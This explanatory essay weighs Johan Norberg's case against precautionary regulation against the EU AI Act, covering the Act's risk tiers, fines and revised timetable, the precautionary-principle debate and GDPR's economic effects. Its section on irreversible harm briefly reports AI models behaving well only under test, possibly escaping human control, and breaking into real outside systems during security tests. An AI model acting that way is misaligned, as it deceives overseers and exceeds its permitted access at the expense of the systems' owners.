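# Johan Norberg on the EU AI Act and precautionary regulation of AI

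## What does Norberg say about regulating AI, and what does the EU AI Act require?

Johan Norberg is a Swedish historian of ideas and a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He made his name with *In Defence of Global Capitalism*, published in Swedish in 2001 as a reply to the anti-globalisation movement. *Progress* (2016) gathers long-run figures on hunger, disease and poverty, and in *Open* (2020) he credits trade, migration and the free exchange of ideas with most of the improvement. The Economist picked both as books of the year, according to the biographical note under Norberg's *Where Did Our Belief in Abundance Come From?* (2023). He returned to defending markets in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023), which Elon Musk endorsed. In *Peak Human* (2025) he studies seven civilisations, from ancient Athens to the modern English-speaking world, and asks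 why golden ages begin and end.

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force that August. According to Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act*, some immediately called it a landmark and others a death knell for Europe's tech sector. Brussels Signal's *EU's vain desire to be AI regulatory boss* (2024), a hostile commentary, treats the law as an expression of the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay acting against it. Norberg's general account of how societies stifle invention suggests a similar criticism, but whether he has applied it to AI is a separate question.

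### Norberg's record on AI and on regulation

Norberg does not mention the AI Act in his long interviews on innovation and on *Peak Human*, or in his 2023 essay on abundance. These are a small part of his large output in Swedish and English, so his view of the law is unknown, and he may have stated it elsewhere.

There is slightly more on his views about AI in general. On 20 May 2026 he talked to Nick Gillespie of the American libertarian magazine Reason. The summary of that episode, *Why Populism Leads to Decline* (2026), lists the promise of artificial intelligence among the subjects, along with his belief that optimism and innovation can still win. An undated episode of the podcast Curious Worldview, *Johan Norberg*, has a chapter of almost eighteen minutes on whether AI will destroy the labour market. These summaries list topics but don't give his arguments. They suggest at most that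 he is hopeful about AI, which is compatible with many views on how to regulate it.

His views on regulating technology at large are much better documented. The fullest statement dates from 19 August 2022, when Walker-Werth and Walker-Werth (2022), in *Johan Norberg on Openness, Innovation, and Flourishing*, interviewed him for The Objective Standard, an American magazine. Norberg argued there that fear of new things once made sense. People who lived close to starvation could not afford a failed experiment with a new crop, so caution kept them alive. Rich societies are in a different position: they can let a hundred experiments run and watch ninety-nine fail, provided the hundredth is worth having. The instinct has outlived its purpose, in his view, and now "it really holds us back". (The reasoning assumes that no single failure among the ninety-nine is ruinous.)

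His main example was genetically modified crops, and his remarks on them are the closest the interview comes to a comment on European rules like the AI Act. EU law requires an authorisation for each genetically modified product, so Thomas Walker-Werth overstated it when he told Norberg that the EU bans such food outright. Norberg said more mildly that Europe had made its market incredibly difficult to open. He argued that farmers and food companies shut off from the new technique invest in the old one, which gives them a reason to tell the public that only the old one is safe. They then lobby to keep the barrier, which becomes harder to remove the longer it stands.

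Norberg also gives examples of people acting first and the rules changing later. Jan Stenbeck, a Swedish entrepreneur, broke the state's hold on television by broadcasting to Sweden by satellite from Britain, after which politicians let in other private channels. Uber survived, Norberg told the same interviewers, partly because it had so many customers by the time city governments tried to stop it. If a company lacks that momentum, he said, politicians can "regulate you out of existence". In Human Progress' *The Pattern Behind History's Golden Ages*, a conversation with his Cato colleague Chelsea Follett, he says that traders in medieval China under the Song dynasty broke through the rules that kept classes and professions apart, and that officials allowed more freedom after seeing the prosperity that followed. Permissionless innovation is the specialist term for a policy that follows this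 order, allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Norberg does not use the term in these conversations, but it describes his approach well.

In *Peak Human*, Norberg uses history to argue that fear can hold societies back. He told Follett that the Ming emperors, who came to power after a period of war and chaos, promised stability and delivered it by letting the fleet rot, burning maps and punishing foreign trade with death. Centuries of stagnation followed. In a passage from the book, reprinted in the Isegoria blog post *Pessimism, the sense that it is hopeless, is a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), he argues that the barriers frightened societies put up deprived them of innovations that could have met the threat. By this argument, precaution can leave a society less able to protect itself. But executing merchants is far more severe than requiring technical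 documentation, so anyone who uses Ming China to argue against the AI Act has to show that milder rules have the same effect.

Norberg also discussed threats to the West in *How to Save Western Civilisation*, an interview with the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. A summary of the interview lists excessive regulation among those threats. It also mentions the slow build-up of veto powers and interest groups, a theme he shares with the economist Mancur Olson. Because the wording is the summary writer's, it confirms little beyond the direction of Norberg's thinking.

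### The case against the Act, and how much of it is his

A case in Norberg's spirit against the AI Act depends on the distinction between ex ante rules and ex post liability. Ex ante rules are duties that a firm must meet before it sells or uses a product, such as crash-testing a new car. Ex post liability is the duty to pay compensation after a product has caused harm, as when a carmaker pays people injured by its faulty brakes. Most countries apply both to most dangerous products, and the dispute is over how much to rely on each.

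The case against precaution starts with its hidden drawbacks, since nobody sees the products that a rule prevented. Much of the cost of compliance is also fixed, so it burdens a small newcomer more than an established firm. Founders and investors respond by going to America. On this view, it would therefore be better to let AI products onto the market and deal with harms once they occur.

Norberg believes that precaution has harms that are easy to miss. He has made this argument about genetically modified crops and innovation in general, and it would need little change to apply to AI.

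The claim about fixed costs is an inference. Norberg describes a political mechanism in European farming, where a barrier gives established producers something to defend and they lobby for it. A fixed compliance cost would favour large firms even if none of them lobbied, because they spread it over more sales. The two mechanisms can reinforce each other, but each needs its own evidence.

The claim that Europe loses firms to America is also inferred from what Norberg has said about people and ideas. He explains the European Enlightenment partly by the continent's fragmentation, which let freethinkers and innovators move to whichever city or country would tolerate them. In the 2022 interview he remarked that one Elon Musk in a place hospitable to innovation does more for the world than he would have done at home. But two of his views are hard to reconcile with any lament about European decline.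 He considers such moves a gain for humanity as a whole, often including the country left behind. He also told Follett that he finds it hard to imagine one part of the world getting far ahead, since other places can now copy ideas faster than ever if they are open to them. On that view, if Europe lost its AI companies, it could still gain a great deal from American ones, so long as it let their products in.

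The best evidence that Norberg prefers to deal with harms afterwards is a passing remark about artificial fertiliser. He credits it with saving two billion lives, grants that it feeds algae in lakes and seas, and calls this a problem that people will have to deal with as well. In this account, the benefit comes first and the repair later. But he does not mention courts, compensation or insurance, so the remark does not show that he favours liability law. Lawsuits also handle pollution from farm fertiliser badly, because so many farms contribute to it.

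### How the AI Act works

Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) describes the law as essentially a product safety regulation. European law already treats toys, lifts and medical devices this way. Legislators set requirements, the manufacturer shows that the product meets them, and a CE mark signals that it may go on sale. The AI Act extends this method to software. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, so the same technique may carry no special duties in a video game but heavy ones in a hospital.

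The Act sorts AI into four tiers of risk. The top tier is unacceptable risk, which covers banned practices such as social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. High-risk systems are used for purposes that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or education, and can be sold only after meeting a long set of requirements. The third tier carries transparency duties. Providers must ensure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark the output of generative AI so that software can recognise it. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector*, criticised this marking duty after Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began to watermark text to comply. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and has almost no obligations.

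The law's ex ante character shows most clearly in the high-risk tier. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants, the Act calls that company the provider and the employer who buys the software the deployer. The provider must first establish whether the tool is high-risk. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, with an exception for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The exception never covers a system that profiles individuals, so a tool that scores candidates on their personal histories will seldom qualify for it.

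The provider must then set up a risk management process that covers the product's whole life. It has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the result. The obvious risk here is that the software marks down women or older applicants. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider has to examine them for bias. The software must log its operation automatically, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security, and allow a person to understand and override its rankings. The provider must also write instructions for the employer and technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance, and keep a documented quality management system that covers its own procedures.

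The last step is the conformity assessment, the formal check that the product meets the requirements. Brussels Signal correctly reports that high-risk applications must be evaluated before they enter the European market, but the provider of a hiring tool does this evaluation itself and doesn't need an outside inspector's approval. The company signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring how the tool performs and report serious incidents. The employer must inform the workers and candidates concerned and assign competent people to oversee the tool. This documented self-assessment is a real burden, but a considerably lighter one than the licensing that new medicines or modified crops go through.

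General-purpose AI models fit this scheme poorly because they have no single use to classify. As City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* points out, the law's basic design predates ChatGPT, and legislators added a part on general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these largest models must also evaluate and stress-test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives them one way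 to show compliance. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Flores Moleón (2026) sees this pairing of binding law and voluntary code as creating tension between public oversight and technology platforms' growing role as co-stewards of the rules. His worry that large companies capture the regulator resembles Norberg's remarks about farm lobbies, though it comes from the opposite political direction.

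The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies, except that small and medium-sized companies generally face the lower one. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that sells a non-compliant hiring tool therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000, while a firm with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million. The fines differ from liability in the sense above because they punish a breach of the rules whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and the money does not go to victims.

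### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act applies in stages, and the EU has already changed them. In autumn 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the law before it had fully taken effect. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind the decision, and that civil society groups that had campaigned for the Act objected. TechSverige, the Swedish tech industry's trade body, says in *Reducing double regulation of AI boosts Europe's competitiveness* (2026) that European companies, including Ericsson and Siemens, had warned of overregulation too. It welcomed the deal that the EU institutions reached in May 2026, which also cut duplicate AI rules for certain sectors.

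The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). It postponed the main high-risk duties six days before they would have begun to apply. It also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that produce fake nude images of real people. The main dates are now as follows.

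| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as the one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The added ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
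| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts |

In December 2026, the seller of applicant-ranking software still has a year before the high-risk duties apply to it. Any figure for what those duties cost a company, or how many companies they drive away, is still a forecast.

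## Why does Norberg reject the precautionary principle, and does his argument hold for AI?

People who argue about the precautionary principle often mean different versions of it. The weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still reject a measure they think costs too much.

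The strong version goes much further. Its best-known text is the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which Reason's *Precautionary Principle* treats as canonical. Under it, any threat to health or the environment justifies precautionary measures, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the person who wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of proof. Taken literally, this means a developer has to prove that an activity is safe before starting it.

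The EU's official version of the principle is closer to the Rio Declaration's. In its 2000 Communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission asked for measures that are proportionate, consistent with earlier ones and open to revision as the science improves. It also asked officials to weigh the benefits and costs of acting against those of not acting. The Commission accepted that some laws, such as those on medicines, make companies prove a product is safe before they sell it, but it did not make this a general rule.

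Norberg does not use the term "precautionary principle" in his long interviews on innovation and *Peak Human*, or in his 2023 essay on abundance, but he attacks the strong version of the principle there. His main example is Europe's barrier to genetically modified crops, which stops farmers from experimenting. He accepts that caution made sense for people close to starvation. None of this conflicts with the Rio Declaration's wording of the principle.

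### Norberg's argument

Part of the argument is that nobody sees what a society loses by blocking an invention. Norberg told Walker-Werth and Walker-Werth a story from Roman historians about a man who showed the emperor a piece of unbreakable glass. After learning that nobody else knew the secret, the emperor had the inventor killed because he feared the glass would make his gold worth less. Norberg granted that the story may be apocryphal, and he used it to make a point about property rights. But it also illustrates how losses from precaution go unseen, since no Roman could miss a glass that never reached the market. The victims of a dangerous product can complain about the regulator who approved it, but people whom a blocked product would have helped don't know that they lost anything.

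Norberg also believes that people learn what works, and what goes wrong, by trying things. In a podcast interview with James Pethokoukis, *My chat (+transcript) with Johan Norberg on the case for capitalism*, he said that companies fail as often as government projects do, but that a company risking its own money gets feedback and changes course. He applied this to safety too, arguing that regulators helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by trying to make banking safe in one uniform way. This steered everyone towards the same highly rated securities, so when those failed, they failed everywhere. He wants decentralisation partly to limit such disasters.

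In the same conversation, he came close to commenting on AI regulation. He named AI, mRNA technology and the new space race as frontier sectors that capital and workers are starting to move into, then complained of "a regulatory situation where we don't want to experiment with the new weird stuff". He didn't mention any particular law, but the remark suggests that he would apply his general view to AI.

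One of Norberg's favourite examples is the Covid vaccine, which he told Pethokoukis innovators came up with in something like three months. Scientists did design the leading vaccines very quickly. But Pfizer and BioNTech then tested theirs on more than 40,000 volunteers, and regulators first authorised it in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The companies had to show that the vaccine was safe and effective before they could sell it. The example is a good argument for fast testing, but not for releasing a product before finding out whether it is safe and works.

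Norberg also argues that people have often been wrong to fear new things. He told Walker-Werth and Walker-Werth that the man who introduced the umbrella to London endured thirty years of abuse. Coach drivers threw rubbish at him and tried to run him over, because people with umbrellas had less need of a covered coach. The bicycle met similar hostility. Norberg ends his essay on abundance with a question the historian Thomas Macaulay asked in 1830: if we see only improvement behind us, why should we expect only deterioration ahead?

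The umbrella is an easy case, though. Early warnings or doubts about asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide proved right. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, part of a long report on such cases, attributes some of the resistance to precaution to scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. In the same report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms cited by critics of precaution and found that only four clearly were false alarms. Most of the cases involved health and environmental hazards, so the count is weak evidence about fears of job losses or embarrassment, but it does weaken any general claim that alarms are usually mistaken.

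The most ambitious part of Norberg's argument is historical. In *Why Civilizations Flourish—and Fail*, Norberg (2025) attributes the rise and decline of seven civilisations to their openness to trade and ideas rather than to geography, ethnicity or religion. His starkest example of a society that closed itself off is Ming China, but he described several others to Human Progress. The Abbasid rulers in Baghdad founded state schools to teach a single orthodoxy, and scientific writing declined where those schools appeared. When England and France invaded the Dutch Republic together in 1672, frightened citizens turned to a strongman, William of Orange, and zealots began to purge the universities. A mob killed the republic's former leader, Johan de Witt, and ate parts of him. Norberg advises counting to ten when we are afraid.

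These stories leave cause and effect unclear. The Dutch panicked because foreign armies were invading, and the war could have damaged the republic even without the panic. Song China was open and inventive, but the Mongols still conquered it, and the Ming closed the country only later. Norberg makes a good case that fear can turn a crisis into a long decline. But the fears he describes were mostly of heretics and foreigners, so we can learn little from them about how a society should treat a machine that might really be dangerous.

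### Sunstein and Thierer

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects more directly to the strong principle. In *Precautions & nature* he argues that it is incoherent, because precautions themselves create risks. Suppose a company develops software that detects tumours. Releasing it could harm patients it misdiagnoses, so a regulator who follows the strong principle must forbid it. But withholding it could harm patients whose tumours doctors overlook, so the regulator must forbid that too, which leaves no permitted option.

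Sunstein thinks people rarely notice this because they look at only some of the risks. One reason is that they trust nature and the status quo. Norberg argues much the same when he points out that tobacco and dying in childbirth are both natural.

Sunstein's objection does not apply to a version of the principle that tells regulators to compare the risks of acting and of not acting, as the Commission's does. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, describes how the ethical debate has moved on from early scepticism and scorn. Sunstein himself defended narrower precautionary principles for irreversible harms and catastrophic harms in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

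Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation. He argues in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that, although many hybrids exist, the crucial choice is the initial legal default. A precautionary default requires innovators to persuade the authorities before going ahead, whereas Thierer's lets them go ahead unless critics make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm. The default matters most when little is known about a technology, as is usual when it is new, because whoever bears the burden of proof then loses.

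Thierer also accepts precaution in some cases. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, he includes harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic among those cases. So two leading critics of the principle accept some precaution against irreversible disaster.

### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates why irreversibility matters so much. Suppose an AI product brings society €100 million of benefits a year, but has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause €300 million of damage a year. The company can release it now, or spend two years on tests that would certainly find the flaw. Waiting costs two years of benefits, or €200 million.

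A company might be able to repair a flaw after a year of use, or nobody might be able to repair it and the damage might continue for fifty years.

| | Expected loss from release now | Loss from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that ends after one year | 10% × €300 million = €30 million | €200 million |
| Harm that lasts fifty years | 10% × €15,000 million = €1,500 million | €200 million |

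In the first case, early release is clearly better unless the chance of a flaw exceeds two in three. In the second, delay is better unless that chance is below about 1.3 per cent. The yearly benefit and damage are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether anyone can stop the harm once it has started. Norberg's argument about a hundred experiments with ninety-nine failures depends on someone being able to stop it.

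The example also assumes that the tests work. If they would find the flaw only one time in ten, delay would save an expected €150 million in the second case and still cost €200 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something while they wait. This strengthens Norberg's position, since some flaws show up only when millions of people use a product. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because if the product is medical, some patients will die before it arrives.

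### Irreversible harm from AI

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that advanced AI belongs in the second row of that table. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares this with releasing a powerful new AI model, which might be very useful but might also escape human control and kill everyone. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows the probability for AI, the benefits are far greater than five minutes, and the driver, unlike an AI company, asks his passengers first. But he thinks these differences, taken together, oblige an AI company to be even more careful than the driver.

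A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström hesitates to judge acceptable risk by such calculations, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. He turns instead to the "Faust parameter", a term coined by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half.

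Norberg's faith in decentralisation makes sense when each failure does limited damage, as when one bank or farm fails. Having more independent experimenters then makes society safer, but it makes society less safe if any one of them could ruin everyone. Norberg told Human Progress that knowledge is now so widely spread that civilisation won't end completely "unless we do something really bad". That is reassuring about the collapse of one country, but it doesn't help against a danger that could reach every country, which is the "something really bad" that worries Häggström.

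Häggström judges the current risk from AI to be well into double-digit percentages, and in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026) he calls AI the greatest risk factor for the rest of the decade. He does not derive the percentage, and a reader who thinks the risk is one in a million need not accept his conclusion. He replies that the burden of proof lies with the developers, which is the strong precautionary principle applied to one technology.

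He also doubts that developers could meet this burden today. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model might behave well only while being tested. Testing can also be dangerous, since testers have to run the model before they know it is safe. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported. Häggström's side can point out that the models did harm during testing, so checks before sale would have come too late. Norberg's side can answer that people could find, disclose and learn from these errors, which is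 how trial and error should work.

Macaulay's question appeals to the past, but no historian can write about a disaster that killed everybody, so people would find a record of survival whether the past dangers had been small or large. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. It applies only to dangers on that scale, since history records many lesser disasters. But whatever the scale, a good outcome is weak evidence that a decision was safe. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and recommended further work, and the test went ahead. The fear was groundless, but the people in charge did not know that for certain. Similarly, the world survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which came the day after the date on Häggström's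 paper, but even someone who put the risk at 10 per cent would have expected that.

The best defence of Norberg accepts the exception but keeps it narrow. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence may come soon, but that most proposals for governing it are premature. He prefers layered technical defences and other measures that we are unlikely to regret however AI develops. A badly designed rule can also be hard to undo, as Norberg's example of farm lobbies shows. Häggström's argument concerns the most powerful models, so it does not justify heavy duties on software that ranks job applicants. Such software's mistakes may be serious for applicants, but an authority can take it off the market. Norberg's argument holds up fairly well for products like that, but it fails for models that could cause irreversible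 harm to everyone, unless the probability of that harm is very low, and his writings on innovation do not show that it is.

### Is the AI Act precautionary?

Critics of the AI Act usually assume that it is precautionary. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, traces current AI rules to risk-management frameworks that grew out of the precautionary principle. It argues that these frameworks suited older "big data" systems better than large language models, and recommends rules for specific applications instead. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* approvingly quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Act's first draft, who has complained that "alarmism and time pressure" do not produce solid laws.

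The precautionary label fits some parts of the Act better than others. The duties on the largest general-purpose models are precautionary in the ordinary sense because they apply before anyone has shown that a given model is dangerous. The rules on hiring software have a different basis, since discrimination by such software is largely a known risk. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers found that it marked down women's applications. EU lawyers call action against known risks prevention and reserve the term precaution for uncertain ones.

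The Act does not follow the strong principle either, since it imposes almost no duties on most AI systems and lets most providers of high-risk ones assess themselves. It also leaves some room for experiment through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under an authority's supervision. Margot Kaminski, an American legal scholar, observed in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that laws of this type usually assume people will adopt the technology and try to make it less harmful.

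The EU calls the Act risk-based. Martin Ebers, who teaches IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, thinks this is the right approach but that the Act does not follow it consistently. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he objects that the legislators looked at the risks of AI without properly weighing its benefits, and drew up the risk categories with little empirical evidence. He also considers the categories too rigid, because a fairly harmless product can carry heavy duties if it belongs to a listed field. Ebers believes the EU can fix much of this through guidelines and standards, without abandoning the law.

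His criticism is close to Norberg's concern about unseen losses. A company that sells a high-risk system cannot avoid the Act's duties by showing that its product does far more good than harm. In this respect the Act falls short of the weighing that the Commission recommended in 2000, though it demands much less than proof of safety.

One reason may be that the legislators wanted to protect rights as well as reduce risks, and people are less willing to trade rights for economic benefits. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* (2026) describes the European model as "rights-driven". It also describes an aim of constraining large technology companies and giving more power to users and smaller firms, which has little to do with precaution.

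## Do Europe's rules protect large firms and drive innovation away?

Norberg accepts large companies but worries about those that no longer have to compete. In 2001 he wrote, "What we have to fear is not size but monopoly." At a 2023 event on *The Capitalist Manifesto* hosted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, he said he wrote the book partly in answer to people who want to "regulate big business out of existence". *The 'Capitalist Manifesto' is Manifestly Wrong*, a hostile review in Current Affairs, quotes the 2001 line against him and objects that airlines, banks and many other industries consolidated after governments deregulated them. Google, too, became dominant in America without a federal privacy law to protect it from newcomers, so rules can't be the only reason large companies stay dominant.

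Norberg told Pethokoukis that the American economy had been slightly smaller than Europe's fifteen years earlier and was now almost a third bigger. That exaggerates the change, because the comparison appears to use market exchange rates and the dollar rose sharply over that period. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, used constant prices in his 2024 report on European competitiveness and found that the EU's shortfall grew from about 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023. Adjusted for the cost of living, the 2023 shortfall was 12 per cent. Norberg did not mention GDPR, the EU's privacy law, in that conversation. He credited America's lead in AI partly to immigration, since more than half of the country's top AI experts have a background in other countries.

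He was more explicit about regulation in a Warsaw lecture, published in Norberg and Balcerowicz's *Why will the free market save the world?* (2025). He said that every regulation blocks the process by which markets discover what works. He recalled that IKEA left Sweden in the 1970s because of taxes and regulations, and that Tetra Pak left too. He also expected investment to go where rules are less bureaucratic and less arbitrary, but he was talking about American tariffs and thought Europe could be the winner.

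Norberg's AI example in the lecture was DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised the industry with its models. It grew out of a hedge fund, in a sector that existed because of deregulation, while China's state-owned firms and universities failed to produce anything comparable. But since 2023 China has required companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them. DeepSeek is therefore a poor argument against rules that apply before a product goes on sale, though it is a good one against state planning.

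### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

A fixed cost can favour large firms, for example if a law requires every company in a market to spend €200,000 a year on a lawyer, documentation and audits, however many customers it has.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| €1 million | 20% |
| €20 million | 1% |
| €100 billion | 0.0002% |

In reality, the large company pays more because it has more products and users. But even if its bill were a thousand times larger, it would be only 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The small company may have to choose between hiring a compliance officer and hiring engineers to improve its product.

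Roslyn Layton, an American telecoms policy researcher, told the US Senate that GDPR helps established firms in other ways too. She said companies had stopped using tracking tools that competed with Google's and Facebook's, and users had become less willing to try unfamiliar platforms. She cited the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit.

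Some large firms that Europe's rules might protect have criticized them. The blog post *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on EU AI regulation* (2024) records that Zuckerberg, of Meta, and Ek, of Spotify, complained in The Economist that laws meant to make Europe more competitive were achieving the opposite. Their complaint doesn't refute Stigler, because a company can sincerely dislike a cost that hurts its rivals even more.

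### What happened after GDPR

GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure some of its effects. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, gives people rights over that data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and it finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the fall in new ones matters more. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new ones also prevents some future hits. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of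 the benefit they get from apps.

This finding closely resembles Norberg's argument about a hundred experiments. But almost any app can have European users, so there is no clean comparison group, and Google tightened its technical requirements for apps in 2018. Some of the lost apps may have made their money by misusing data. The finding applies best to small consumer AI products built by one or two people, and less well to hospital software, whose makers already need lawyers and certificates.

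In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The American comparison controls for worldwide market swings, but the data cover only about four months under the new law. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators behaved, and European venture funding reached a record in 2021 with GDPR fully in force. For AI, the study is decent evidence that a large new law deters investors at first.

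Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested the claim about incumbents most directly, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. One week after GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

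Something similar could happen with AI. An employer who buys software to rank job applicants takes on duties under the AI Act and may feel safer with a supplier that has a large legal department. The rebound suggests that buyers become less cautious once they understand a law, unless regulators keep pressuring them.

Mert Demirer and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that, two years after GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did about 15 per cent less computing. This is the result that bears most directly on AI, because models need data and computing power. Privacy regulators might call part of that a success, since one aim of the law was to stop companies hoarding data.

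Critics and defenders of GDPR can agree that Google and Facebook benefited from it but draw opposite lessons. Silicon Continent argues that evidence is mounting that the law does Europe's tech sector more harm than good. European Policy Centre's *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* instead blames weak enforcement, above all in Ireland, where most of the American giants have their European headquarters. On this view, fully applying the law would remove the giants' advantage and give European start-ups room to grow. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but that was five years after the law took effect. The Johnson study gives the enforcement argument only limited support, because market concentration lasted longest where regulators were most attentive.

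### What the AI Act costs a company

When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it forecast that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A background study that consultants prepared for the Commission estimated that a provider starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the required quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

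The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes most technology regulation, used the larger numbers. It calculated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk system, or 40 per cent of its profit if it earned a typical margin of 10 per cent. It put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the background study, replied that this misread their figures. They pointed out that many companies already have a quality management system and that most AI systems are not high-risk.

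Both sides have a point, because the cost varies widely between firms. A medical software company that already follows a quality standard may pay little extra. Critics worry more about firms such as a start-up with a turnover of €1 million and no quality system. Its set-up cost alone (the fixed cost in the table above) would be a fifth to a third of a year's revenue.

The legislators foresaw this problem and gave small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, normally free of charge, and a simplified form for their technical documentation. Companies with fewer than ten employees can also run a simpler quality management system. Lawmakers have since accepted part of the criticism and used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the high-risk duties. But firms still have to work out what the law requires. ECIPE's *Should the EU pause its AI Act?* argues that firms which can't tell whether their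 product will comply may never invest in developing it.

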